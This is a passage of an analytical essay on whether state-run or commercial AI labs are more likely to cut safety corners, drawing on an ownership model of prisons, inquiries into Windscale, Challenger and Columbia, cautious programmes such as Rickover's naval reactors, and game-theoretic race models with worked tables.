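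In the model, a manager puts effort e into finding savings, which cuts costs by c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Society does best when the savings minus the lost quality and the manager's effort, c(e) − b(e) − e, are as large as possible. A private owner keeps the savings and needs nobody's permission, so he maximises c(e) − e and ignores b(e).

A public manager has to get the government's approval first, because the government owns the facility. The government can see the damage as well as the saving, so the two of them bargain over the net gain, c(e) − b(e), and split it. The manager gets at most half, and less if the government could hire someone else to carry out his idea. Hart and colleagues write his share as λ/2, where λ ranges from 0 if anyone could replace him to 1 if no one could.

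Suppose c(e) = 4√e, b(e) = 3√e and λ = ½, so the public manager gets a quarter of the net gain. Society's gain, √e − e, is greatest where its slope is zero, which is where 1/(2√e) = 1, so e = 0.25. The same calculation gives the other two rows.

| Who chooses | What the chooser maximises | Effort e | Quality loss b(e) | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | √e − e | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
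| Private owner | 4√e − e | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Public manager | ¼√e − e | 1/64 | 0.375 | 0.11 |

(Hart and colleagues assume that each extra unit of effort does at least as much damage as the one before, which 3√e doesn't satisfy. The net gain √e still has the shape that their argument needs.)

The public manager cuts too little, since society would accept a quality loss of 1.5 in return for the savings. But the private owner cuts so much that society would be better off with no savings.

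Hart and colleagues also find that weak incentives lead public managers to put less effort into raising quality than private owners do, unless the managers are irreplaceable. This counts against public provision. A private owner gets half the value of an improvement because he has to negotiate a higher price with the government, while the public manager in this example gets a quarter. If effort i produces improvements worth 4√i, society's net gain from them is 3 under the private owner and 1.75 under the public manager. Public ownership is still better overall, with a net gain of about 1.9 compared with 1 under private ownership. If improvements are worth twice as much, 8√i, private ownership is better overall, with a net gain of 10 compared with about 7.

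This matters a great deal for AI because much of safety work is invention, and nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful AI system reliably safe. A public lab might faithfully run every existing test and add few new ones. In the model, one remedy is to put the lab in the hands of scientists who are hard to replace. If they were impossible to replace (λ = 1), they would have as much reason as a private owner to improve quality and still little reason to cut it.

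### From prisons to AI labs

The model's predictions depend on who controls the facility in situations the contract doesn't cover, and paying for the work doesn't give a government that control. Hart and colleagues treat a company that runs a government-owned prison as a private owner for as long as it has the right to run it. By that standard, a Korean company that builds a national model but makes its own decisions about testing is private too, however much of the computing the state provides. The theory therefore gives reason to expect more care from public research labs such as the Swiss one, but not from subsidized companies.

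The state may not monitor such a company well either. Hart and colleagues describe a privately run immigration detention centre in New Jersey whose operator told guards not to share information with the government officials on site. They add that the immigration service, whose officials also had weak incentives, did not do all it could to enforce the contract.

The model is also about services that a government buys, but AI companies sell to millions of other customers. Hart and colleagues expect competition to correct a private supplier's incentives where customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, since a worse product fetches a lower price. They make an exception for health care because patients often can't tell when a hospital has skimped. Buyers of AI are no better at telling when a lab has dropped tests for rare dangers, so competition probably does little to correct a commercial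 lab's incentive to skip them.

A defender of commercial labs could point to weapons. Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers for these because innovation matters enormously and a contract can specify what the weapon must do. Innovation matters enormously in AI too, but the safety of a general-purpose model is, at least for now, much harder to specify than the range of a missile.

One of the model's assumptions favours private owners too much. Hart and colleagues rule out savings that do more damage than they are worth, though they say that this case is easy to analyse. With AI, a few weeks saved on testing could contribute to a catastrophe. If b(e) were 5√e, every saving would leave society worse off. The private owner would still choose e = 4, but the public manager would make no savings because there would be no net gain to share.

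The bigger problem is that the whole result depends on the public manager's weak incentives, which a minister can strengthen by setting a date. Suppose the ministry can't tell that the lab has dropped some tests, as outsiders usually can't. The bargaining is then over the savings alone, and a manager who gets a quarter of them maximises √e − e. He chooses e = 0.25, and the quality loss rises from 0.375 to 1.5. Now suppose the minister announces a launch date and makes it clear that the manager's job depends on meeting it. If the time saved is worth twice as much to him as before, he maximises 2√e − e and chooses e = 1, with a loss of 3. If it is worth as much to him as to a private owner, he chooses e = 4, with a loss of 6, so public ownership makes no difference to the loss.

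In this model, public ownership protects quality only if the manager has little to gain from speed or the government can see how speed harms quality. Hart and colleagues do consider self-serving politicians, but they have in mind those who take bribes or give jobs to supporters. A politician who wants a national AI model ready for a summit is a different problem, and their theory gives no reason to think such politicians are rare.

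### When the money or the staff run short

Public money can run out too. Petropoulos and colleagues admit that the first €35 billion can't sustain their institution indefinitely, partly because AI chips last about four years on average. They want long commitments like those of CERN's members, who in theory can't withdraw for at least seven years. Without such commitments, a lab has to impress funders such as finance ministries before each renewal, which is easier to do with a capable model than with thorough tests.

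That pressure is still gentler than what a company faces when its customers can leave next month, but it is competitive. Tan and colleagues observe that national labs and companies both have incentives to compete "over markets, funding, and prestige". A lab that loses such a contest may lose its whole budget, whereas a company that loses a customer usually has others.

Public funding is harder to renew when a lab's models go unused. Tan and colleagues, who support public AI, describe a landscape of publicly funded models that are "not actually being used". Vincent and colleagues had warned two years earlier that a public model has to be competitive with private ones or risk irrelevance. (Joshua Tan worked on both papers.) Tan and colleagues blame bureaucracy, a lack of risk capital and product skills, and high sensitivity to legal risk, for instance over copyright. They list this sensitivity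 as a handicap, but a lab that worries about whether it may lawfully use its training data is being careful. This is a small piece of evidence that public labs are more cautious, but fear of a copyright claim doesn't show that a lab would delay a model over a biological risk.

A careful lab also needs staff who know what to look for, and public employers struggle to match what AI companies pay. Auditors quoted by Petropoulos and colleagues reported that EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of a 2023 recruitment drive. The EU's AI Office had trouble finding a lead scientific adviser. But public bodies can sometimes recruit the experts they need, as the UK's AI Safety Institute did when it got through the red tape quickly and hired well-known researchers.

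Lack of access to the best models may be harder to fix than low pay. Chatham House expects that a public institute devoted to safety would probably not control the most capable systems and would have to rely on companies for information about them. Its researchers would learn of new dangers late, and some good candidates would stay away for that reason. Even without pressure to cut corners, a public lab in this position might release a model without a difficult test because nobody there could run the test.

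Tan and colleagues want to solve these problems with a "Public AI Company", modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments set up to compete with American firms. Its managers would base commercial decisions on what customers need, "not political favor", and its long-term success would depend on competing with products such as ChatGPT and Claude. This could well produce a public model that people use, but competing for customers would also bring back much of the pressure that public funding was supposed to remove.

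Petropoulos and colleagues would keep the institution under public control but let it pay competitive salaries. They would also reserve at least a quarter of its spending on computing and staff for basic research into how AI works and how to make it reliable. They expect that, without such a rule, resources would drift towards "quick wins and immediate applications".

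## Deadlines and prestige in state nuclear and space programmes

Reserving a budget for basic research would not protect a public lab from a minister's deadline. In the prison model, a public manager whose job depends on a launch date may cut quality as much as a private owner would. That example is hypothetical, but official inquiries into the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 show how a government's demands can reach engineers. Other state programmes faced similar demands and still stopped for a year or more to fix problems.

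### Windscale and the hydrogen bomb

The two Windscale piles, on the coast of north-west England, were graphite reactors fuelled with uranium, and fans cooled them by blowing air through the graphite. Together they were meant to produce 100 kilograms of plutonium a year for Britain's atomic bombs, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Prestige was part of the purpose from the start. *Windscale fire*, an encyclopaedia article, quotes William Penney, who led the weapons work, calling the bomb "the discriminative test for a first-class power". The timetable was already tight in 1950, when workers trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cartridges on site rather than wait (Lowry 2017).

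A bigger demand followed in 1954. The United States tested a very powerful hydrogen bomb in March, and the British government decided that summer to build its own. It hoped that a working bomb would persuade the Americans to share nuclear secrets again, and it wanted to test one before an international ban could prevent it. So Britain had a political deadline, though no fixed date. The designers wanted tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but Windscale was built to make only plutonium, as Daxue Sun points out in a history of the accident. To make tritium, the operators loaded the piles with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily.

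It is hard to identify one safety measure that was compromised. Radiation knocks atoms in graphite out of place, storing energy that can later escape as sudden heat. To prevent this, Windscale's operators periodically stopped production and gently warmed the pile, a process called annealing. They had lengthened the interval between anneals, and the pile's thermometers were in the wrong places to show the hottest parts of the core during annealing. Lorna Arnold's official history describes annealing as always rather experimental, according to RogerBW's review, *Windscale 1957, Lorna Arnold* (2015).

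Operators at Windscale began to anneal Pile 1 on 7 October 1957. The next day they thought the release of energy was fading and heated the core again. By 10 October, uranium was burning. Tom Tuohy, a senior manager, eventually had water pumped into the reactor for thirty hours, despite the risk of an explosion. The authorities confiscated milk from 200 square miles of countryside, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*. Later studies estimated that the release caused up to about 240 cancers. The release would have been worse without the filters at the top of the chimneys. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them late in construction despite the cost and delay, which shows that a senior scientist could still add a safety measure to a rushed project.

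Penney himself led the inquiry. His committee sat at Windscale from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits, according to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The committee blamed the second heating, which the operators had applied too soon and too fast, and criticised the instruments and the organisation. It concentrated on the operation rather than the demand behind it. Arnold, who wrote decades later, is the main source for the connection to the bomb. As RogerBW summarises her account, the main cause was outside pressure to make tritium as fast as possible, combined with the designers' ignorance of the energy stored in graphite. That ignorance would have been dangerous even without any hurry, so it is unclear how much the deadline added to the danger.

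Penney's committee was not much of an independent check, since he also ran the weapons establishment that needed the tritium. According to Hansard (1957), the record of parliamentary debates, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was asked in the House of Commons on 8 November for a completely independent committee. He replied that all the real experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority in one way or another.

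Macmillan published what he called a "less technical version" of Penney's report, and the original stayed secret for decades. He described the anneal as routine maintenance and said there was no evidence of significant harm to any person, animal or property. When an MP raised the export value of nuclear power stations, Macmillan assured him that civil stations could not have this kind of accident. He also had a diplomatic reason for discretion, because he was trying to convince the Americans that Britain was a competent partner. On the day of his statement, Britain exploded its first fully successful hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, and the Americans agreed to share secrets the following year.

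In terms of the rule for skipping a step, the hydrogen bomb raised V, the value of success, while secrecy reduced L, the government's loss from an accident. Secrecy did not protect the operators, and the published account left them with much of the blame.

### Challenger and the flight rate

The US space agency, NASA, was under pressure to meet a shuttle flight rate rather than a single deadline. In 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the pressure to several sources. NASA had long advertised the shuttle as routine and economical, which it could be only if it flew often. In July 1982, President Reagan made it the country's main launch vehicle and told NASA to make it fully operational and cost-effective. Though a state agency, NASA also faced pressure much like a commercial company's,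 because customers had booked satellite launches and Congress and the White House wanted internationally competitive prices.

NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985, and even that strained its resources. Some staff at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida worked 72-hour weeks. Spare parts were so scarce that technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts for Challenger from other shuttles. Astronauts had less and less time to train, and one told the commission that somebody would soon have had to stand up and ask for a delay. NASA also added a senator to one flight and a congressman to another at short notice, and each late change disrupted several later missions. A manager who had complained about such changes said that the political advantages outweighed his objections.

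A rubber seal failed in one of Challenger's two booster rockets. The boosters were built in segments, and pairs of these seals, called O-rings, stopped hot gas from escaping at the joints. Since 1982 NASA had classed the joint as one that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. After an eroded seal was found in 1985, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

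On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, learned that the next morning would be very cold, with 26°F (−3°C) forecast for the launch. The boosters' rubber seals were stiffer and slower to seal in the cold, and the worst leak so far had come on the coldest launch, at 53°F (12°C). In a telephone conference that evening, the company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. The Rogers Commission published long extracts from participants' testimony about what happened next.

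Mulloy challenged the engineers' reasoning. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and at about 11 p.m. the company told NASA that its data were inconclusive and recommended a launch. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

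Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night its engineers found themselves trying to prove that they would fail. Boisjoly couldn't put a number on the danger. An engineer who can't measure Δr, the added chance of an accident, will lose the argument if everybody treats an unproven risk as zero. Mulloy's side could point to 24 shuttle flights under the existing rules. Mulloy also admitted to saying something like the remark others remembered, that NASA might not launch until April with a 53-degree limit.

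NASA had called off a launch attempt that same day because of strong crosswinds. It had a written limit for wind but none for the temperature of the joints, so it cancelled for wind without a debate. Mulloy objected to writing a new limit on the eve of a flight. His objection was reasonable, because limits written the night before a launch are often bad, but NASA had seen the leaks for years and had not used that time to write a better one.

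Reporters suspected that the White House had wanted Challenger in orbit for the president's State of the Union address. The commission questioned everyone involved in the decision under oath and found no outside pressure to launch that day. Officials who might share the blame had reason to deny any pressure, but nobody else reported it either. The finding doesn't rule out political responsibility, because politicians had helped to set the flight rate years earlier, and by January 1986 managers had built their schedules around it and were under pressure to launch without any request from the White House.

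Commercial pressure also contributed to the failure. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position, against the views of their own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer", as a commercial supplier might with any customer it depended on. That customer was a government agency with an unrealistic schedule, so state and commercial pressures worked in the same direction.

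### Columbia and 19 February 2004

The Columbia accident is the clearest case of a political deadline, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces that deadline month by month. In 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget. To save money, a task force recommended no more than four shuttle flights a year to the station, and planners rearranged the assembly work to fit. The new plan set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the American core of the station.

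Managers thought the date realistic and assumed they could move it if they had to. But NASA was on probation with the White House and Congress, and it meant to regain their trust by meeting the date. Employees associated the date with Sean O'Keefe, NASA's new head, who had proposed the plan for managing the station while he was at the White House budget office. One employee told the board he didn't know whether missing the date would mean the end of NASA.

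By the late summer of 2002, technical problems had used up the spare time in the schedule, and NASA needed ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the deadline. In the two programme managers' monthly briefings to O'Keefe, more than half of the slides were typically about the days of margin left. Staff found extra days by reducing structural inspections of the shuttles, testing station hardware less and planning to work through holidays. Seven flight controllers on Columbia's last mission lacked current certification. The board thought managers had either agreed to put off recertifying them or been too busy to notice the lapse.

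On 7 October 2002, a piece of foam broke off the external fuel tank during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of the boosters. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly". Under that label, NASA would have had to solve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. NASA had used the label for every earlier loss that it had noticed from that part of the tank. This time managers called it an "action", with a report due on 5 December, although the next shuttle was to launch on 10 November. They later moved the due date past Columbia's flight as well, so two more crews flew before the report was due.

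According to a presentation on whether to fly, foam had never been a safety problem, and NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the same area would not shed foam. When the board counted properly, it found foam losses on about 10 per cent of flights. Over ten flights, a 1 per cent risk per flight gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one foam loss (1 − 0.99¹⁰), while a 10 per cent risk gives about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Most of these losses would do little harm, but NASA was planning its busiest period in years using a risk estimate that was too low by a factor of ten.

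A safety rule added to the pressure from the deadline. It limited station crews to 180 days in orbit, and the next flight had to bring home a crew that was about to exceed that limit. Habit mattered too, because foam had struck the shuttle on flight after flight without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to something the design never allowed, because it hasn't hurt them yet.

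The space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam struck its left wing 82 seconds later. Engineers and managers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit but never got them. Analysts estimated the damage with a computer model that had been tested only on debris about 400 times smaller. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked mostly what the strike would mean for the next flight. She had attended the meeting that accepted the case for flying with the foam problem, and she wrote in an email that the case "was lousy then and still is". Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

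The board concluded that the commitment to the date influenced many decisions before the launch and "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. It had stronger evidence that the pressure existed. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) recounts that Harold Gehman, the admiral who led the board, said every manager denied any schedule pressure, while the workers all reported a lot of it. The board believed the workers. An investigator who interviewed only the managers would have missed the problem.

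The shortcuts probably couldn't have made Node 2 fly on time. In December 2002 the programme managers expected it to fly a month or two late, yet their target stayed the same. Δp, the added chance of success from skipping a step, was therefore close to zero for NASA as a whole, and under the simple rule it should have skipped nothing. But NASA praised its staff for each day they saved, whether or not Node 2 flew on time. The rule treats a lab as a single person weighing gains and losses. In a large organisation with a deadline, many people may each accept a small risk for a small reward, without anybody adding up the risks.

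### Programmes that stopped

NASA had already shown that it could halt a programme with a much more famous deadline. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. On 27 January 1967, a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen and contained a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch quickly. NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months while it redesigned the hatch, replaced materials and wiring, and changed the cabin gas used at launch. Apollo 11 still landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before the deadline.

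Nearly three years remained before the deadline when the fire happened, so NASA could accept most of the delay without giving up its goal. The halt also came only after three men had died. Had NASA been as careful before the fire, it would not have locked them into that cabin. NASA was in a hurry again by late 1968. It took the risk of sending the second crewed Apollo flight around the Moon, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would do so first, and people remember the decision as bold because the flight succeeded.

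The halt after Challenger lasted longer, at 32 months. NASA redesigned the booster joints, and Reagan stopped the shuttle from launching commercial satellites, which removed one reason for the high flight rate. A supposedly fixed launch date also proved movable. Before the accident, NASA was rushing to fly a rocket stage called Centaur, full of volatile fuel, inside the shuttle's cargo bay. Two space probes had to launch with it in May 1986 or wait a year for the planets to line up again. NASA had already granted several safety waivers, and had postponed improvements to the first two Centaurs because of the rush. After the accident, it first allotted more than $75 million for those improvements, according to the Rogers Commission, and then cancelled the shuttle version. The Galileo probe left in 1989 on a different rocket stage and a slower route, and still reached Jupiter.

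The US Navy's reactor programme is better evidence, because it seems to have been careful from the beginning. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, led a small group that began work at Oak Ridge in 1946. Within seven years, according to Krahn's *Naval Reactors (NR)*, his organisation was running the country's first power reactor. The first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, went to sea in January 1955. The United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union, and Rickover had promised the Navy a submarine on an ambitious schedule, yet his programme became known for insisting on technical standards even when that meant delays.

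Rickover had unusual power because he held posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which let him approve designs without asking the admirals who wanted the ships. He chose the officers who would run the reactors and demanded reports directly from engineers. The headquarters stayed small, with few layers of management between an engineer and the director. He ran the programme for more than thirty years, so he would have to live with the results of a shortcut, unlike an official who expects to move on after two or three years. His successors serve eight-year terms.

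After the Columbia accident, Congress asked whether NASA could copy the Navy's safety practices. At a 2003 hearing reported by SpaceNews, Gehman warned that cost and schedule pressures would return within a year or so. He wanted a process that would bring up safety problems without relying on senior managers to intervene. NASA had begun studying the Navy before the accident, and its progress report (NASA, 2003) covers visits to Rickover's old organisation and to the Navy's wider submarine safety programme.

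The Navy set up that wider programme after the nuclear submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. A pipe had probably failed, and the reactor's shutdown left the submarine without the power to reach the surface. The new rules separated the manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule from the engineers who set its technical standards and the staff who checked compliance. A submarine needed certification before it could dive without restrictions. But the Navy put off the full safety work on another submarine, Scorpion, to keep it in service, and Scorpion was lost in 1968. Nobody knows whether that work would have saved it.

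There are also reasons for caution about Rickover's record. The Navy reports that the programme has never had a reactor accident, but many details are secret and no outside regulator licensed his reactors. Krahn was a former engineer on the Naval Reactors staff. Rickover was independent of the people who wanted submarines quickly, but not of his own programme. A less stubborn man with the same powers might have used them to speed up the work.

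CERN sent the first beams round the Large Hadron Collider on 10 September 2008, with the world's press watching. Nine days later, during a high-current test, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets failed. Tonnes of helium escaped and pushed heavy magnets off their supports, but nobody was hurt. CERN had circulated the first beams before finishing the high-current tests on that part of the ring. This was reasonable for low-energy beams, but it meant that CERN celebrated the collider's start before testing was complete.

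The collider stayed shut for 14 months while CERN repaired the damaged section and installed better protection. Meanwhile, physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, were competing to find the Higgs boson, then undiscovered, with an older machine. When CERN restarted the collider, engineers still didn't trust some of the remaining connections, so the laboratory ran it at about half its design energy and put off higher energies until after a two-year shutdown that began in 2013. It still found the Higgs boson in 2012. The engineers' caution may have survived partly because scientists could do research at the reduced energy instead of arguing for an early return to full energy.

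### What differed

The cautious programmes were not all open, rich or free of rivals. The table compares them with the programmes that had the three accidents, on features that might explain the difference.

| Programme | Who judged whether it was safe | Could the date move? | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, before the fire | The authority that ran the piles | A little, but a test ban might come first | Almost nothing |
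| Challenger | NASA's managers, on a contractor's advice | Yes, and it often had | A good deal, but not the seal problem |
| Columbia | Managers who also answered for the schedule | In principle, but nobody wanted to ask | A good deal |
| Apollo, after the fire | NASA, with Congress watching closely | Within the decade | A good deal |
| Rickover's reactors | Engineers who did not answer to the fleet | Yes, if Rickover insisted | Little |
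| Large Hadron Collider, after the failure | CERN's own engineers and outside reviewers | Yes | A good deal |

An independent technical authority seems to matter most, but a safety office alone isn't enough. NASA had one when Columbia flew, and it produced the 99 per cent figure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* found that the shuttle's safety staff often accepted critical risks without analysis to support them. Unlike NASA's safety office, Rickover's engineers set the standards themselves, and the people who wanted the ships couldn't waive them.

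A formal power to stop an operation can be hard to use in practice. NASA told the Columbia board that any employee could halt an operation at a hint of trouble, but the board found that this did not reflect reality. Thiokol had a better claim to a veto, because Hardy had said that he would not launch over its objections, but its managers gave that veto up within half an hour. They depended on NASA for business, and stopping the launch would have displeased their customer. An AI evaluator that depends on a lab for its contracts would be in much the same position, whether the lab was public or private.

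Movable launch dates help, but it matters more who has to ask for a delay and what happens to them for asking. Nobody at NASA wanted to be the one to say that the Node 2 date was impossible. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA review its deadlines regularly and make sure it understood any extra risk it took to meet them. Regular reviews would make moving a date a routine decision rather than an admission of failure, and governments that attach launch dates to national AI models could adopt them too. Written limits, agreed well before the launch, help for a similar reason. On 27 January 1986 a wind limit postponed the launch of Challenger, but that evening managers overruled engineers who advised against launching in the cold the next morning.

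Secrecy has a less obvious effect. Rickover's programme was among the most secret of these and perhaps the most careful, while NASA lost two shuttles even though reporters attended every launch. Openness to the public didn't help much when the important facts never reached NASA's own leaders. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", a lack of communication between the layers of an organisation. Official secrecy did more damage after the Windscale accident, when it kept the full findings from other engineers and spared the government a public argument about its bomb. The American shuttle inquiries named managers, published their emails and testimony, and criticised the schedules that politicians had encouraged. NASA still repeated much of the Challenger mistake 17 years later, so even a very good inquiry may not have a lasting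 effect.

### Why famous accidents can't settle the comparison

These cases were chosen because something went wrong or because somebody became famous for preventing it. Investigators study flights that end in disaster and search the records for the decisions that caused it. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before Challenger's last launch, and it must have made many hurried decisions for those flights too. If investigators had searched the files of a successful flight as thoroughly, they might have found almost as many waivers. The two shuttle losses show that schedule pressure can affect an engineer's decision, but not how often it does or how many corners an unhurried programme would have cut.

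The halts are biased evidence too, because Apollo, the shuttle and the collider all stopped after a very public failure, when carrying on would have been hard to defend. They are better evidence of how state programmes recover than of whether those programmes would delay a launch because of a warning. The best example here on the second question is Rickover's, but it depends heavily on one man and on records that outsiders can't inspect.

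These cases also cannot establish whether companies would have done better. No private firm was making tritium for a hydrogen bomb in 1957 or flying people to a space station in 2003. A company in NASA's position might have abandoned the shuttle as unprofitable long before Columbia, or it might have flown more often to cover its costs. The managers who withdrew the warning worked for a company, Thiokol. The British government's R101 airship had a commercial counterpart developed for the same task at the same time, but few other state projects have had one.

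## Rivalry between states and rivalry between companies in race models

Few state projects had a commercial counterpart, so history alone can't show whether rivalry between states is more dangerous than rivalry between companies. Race models use game theory to study the question. Several competitors each decide how much care to take while trying to finish first, and the modeller works out what each would choose given the others' choices. These models can't predict the chance of a real disaster, but they can show which differences between states and companies would matter.

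In AI, both companies and states compete. Commercial labs race to release models, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government may likewise avoid safety measures that slow its developers if it thinks other countries are not using them.

### The number of racers and their enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

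A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The weight of capability is μ. When μ is large, teams differ so much in ability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain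 equals the loss:

(ε/μ) × se = ε/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If μ/(ne) is more than 1, the team takes full precautions (s = 1). This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result and is a version of the rule for skipping a step, with V = se and Δp = ε/μ.

The number of teams (n) and their enmity (e) matter only through their product, ne. The table shows example races with μ = 1. The values of e are illustrative, because the model has no way to measure enmity. They reflect the common view that a state fears a rival's victory more than a company does, since a company's owners could still benefit from a safe AI that somebody else built.

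| Race | n | e | Safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hostile states | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Two states on better terms | 2 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% |
| Five companies | 5 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Ten companies | 10 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 67% |

Two hostile states are more dangerous here than five companies but less dangerous than ten. Which kind of rivalry is more dangerous in the model therefore depends on the numbers used.

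With five companies and an enmity of 0.3, the number of teams times enmity (ne) was 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. If governments combined the companies into two national projects, the race would become safer only if the enmity between the projects were below 1.5/2 = 0.75. Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers and list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. A merger between rivals from different countries could plausibly do so, but combining all the labs in one country to beat another country's labs could easily increase enmity.

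The formula doesn't apply to a single project for the whole world. A team without rivals can't improve its chance of winning by taking risks, so it takes full precautions.

Real labs know a good deal about one another, since they publish test scores and sell access to their models. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which every team knows every capability. The most capable team always wins, but it can't be so careful that the runner-up would want to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to win. It prefers to let the leader win, and get s(1 − e), as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e). The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

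s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

The probability of disaster, averaged over all the leads that chance might produce, is 67 per cent for the two hostile states and 51 per cent for the five companies. Both figures are higher than when no competitor has any information, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks.

Secrecy also makes it harder to agree on restraint, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, so this result doesn't necessarily favour secretive state projects. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The results differ largely because the competitors have different options. Armstrong's teams each make one choice and can't bargain, so they can use information about a rival only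 to decide how much risk to take. Competitors that hope to slow down together need to see whether the others are doing so.

### When a laggard gambles

Armstrong's teams start as equals, but real competitors often know they are behind. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) examines when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

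An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows why. Suppose that a laggard is sure to lose if it waits, which leaves it with 1 − e. If it deploys a risky system now, it wins with probability p, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses as before. Gambling pays when

p × e > d × (1 − e)

The table sets d at 0.1.

| Laggard | p | e | Gain p × e | Loss d × (1 − e) | Decision |
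|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind, mild enmity | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | Waits |
| Close behind, strong enmity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.02 | Gambles |
| Far behind, strong enmity | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.02 | Waits |

A laggard that catches up has less reason to gamble. It understands the technology better, so it can have the same chance of winning with less risk, and it may also win by waiting.

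On this argument, the most worrying developer is a state-backed lab slightly behind an enemy's lab. A company slightly behind a commercial rival would more often wait, unless losing would bankrupt it, in which case its enmity (e) is high too. South Korea's national labs are also behind, but many of the labs ahead of them belong to an ally, so enmity is unlikely to be their main reason to hurry.

There is some experimental evidence that falling behind encourages risk even when the rival is not an enemy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but they built up a risk to the participant who made them. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on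 the version. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead.

These findings came from exploratory analyses, and the participants were not running labs or governments. But they also had no national cause to defend, so a desire not to lose may be enough to make those who are behind take risks. That would apply to company staff as much as to ministry staff.

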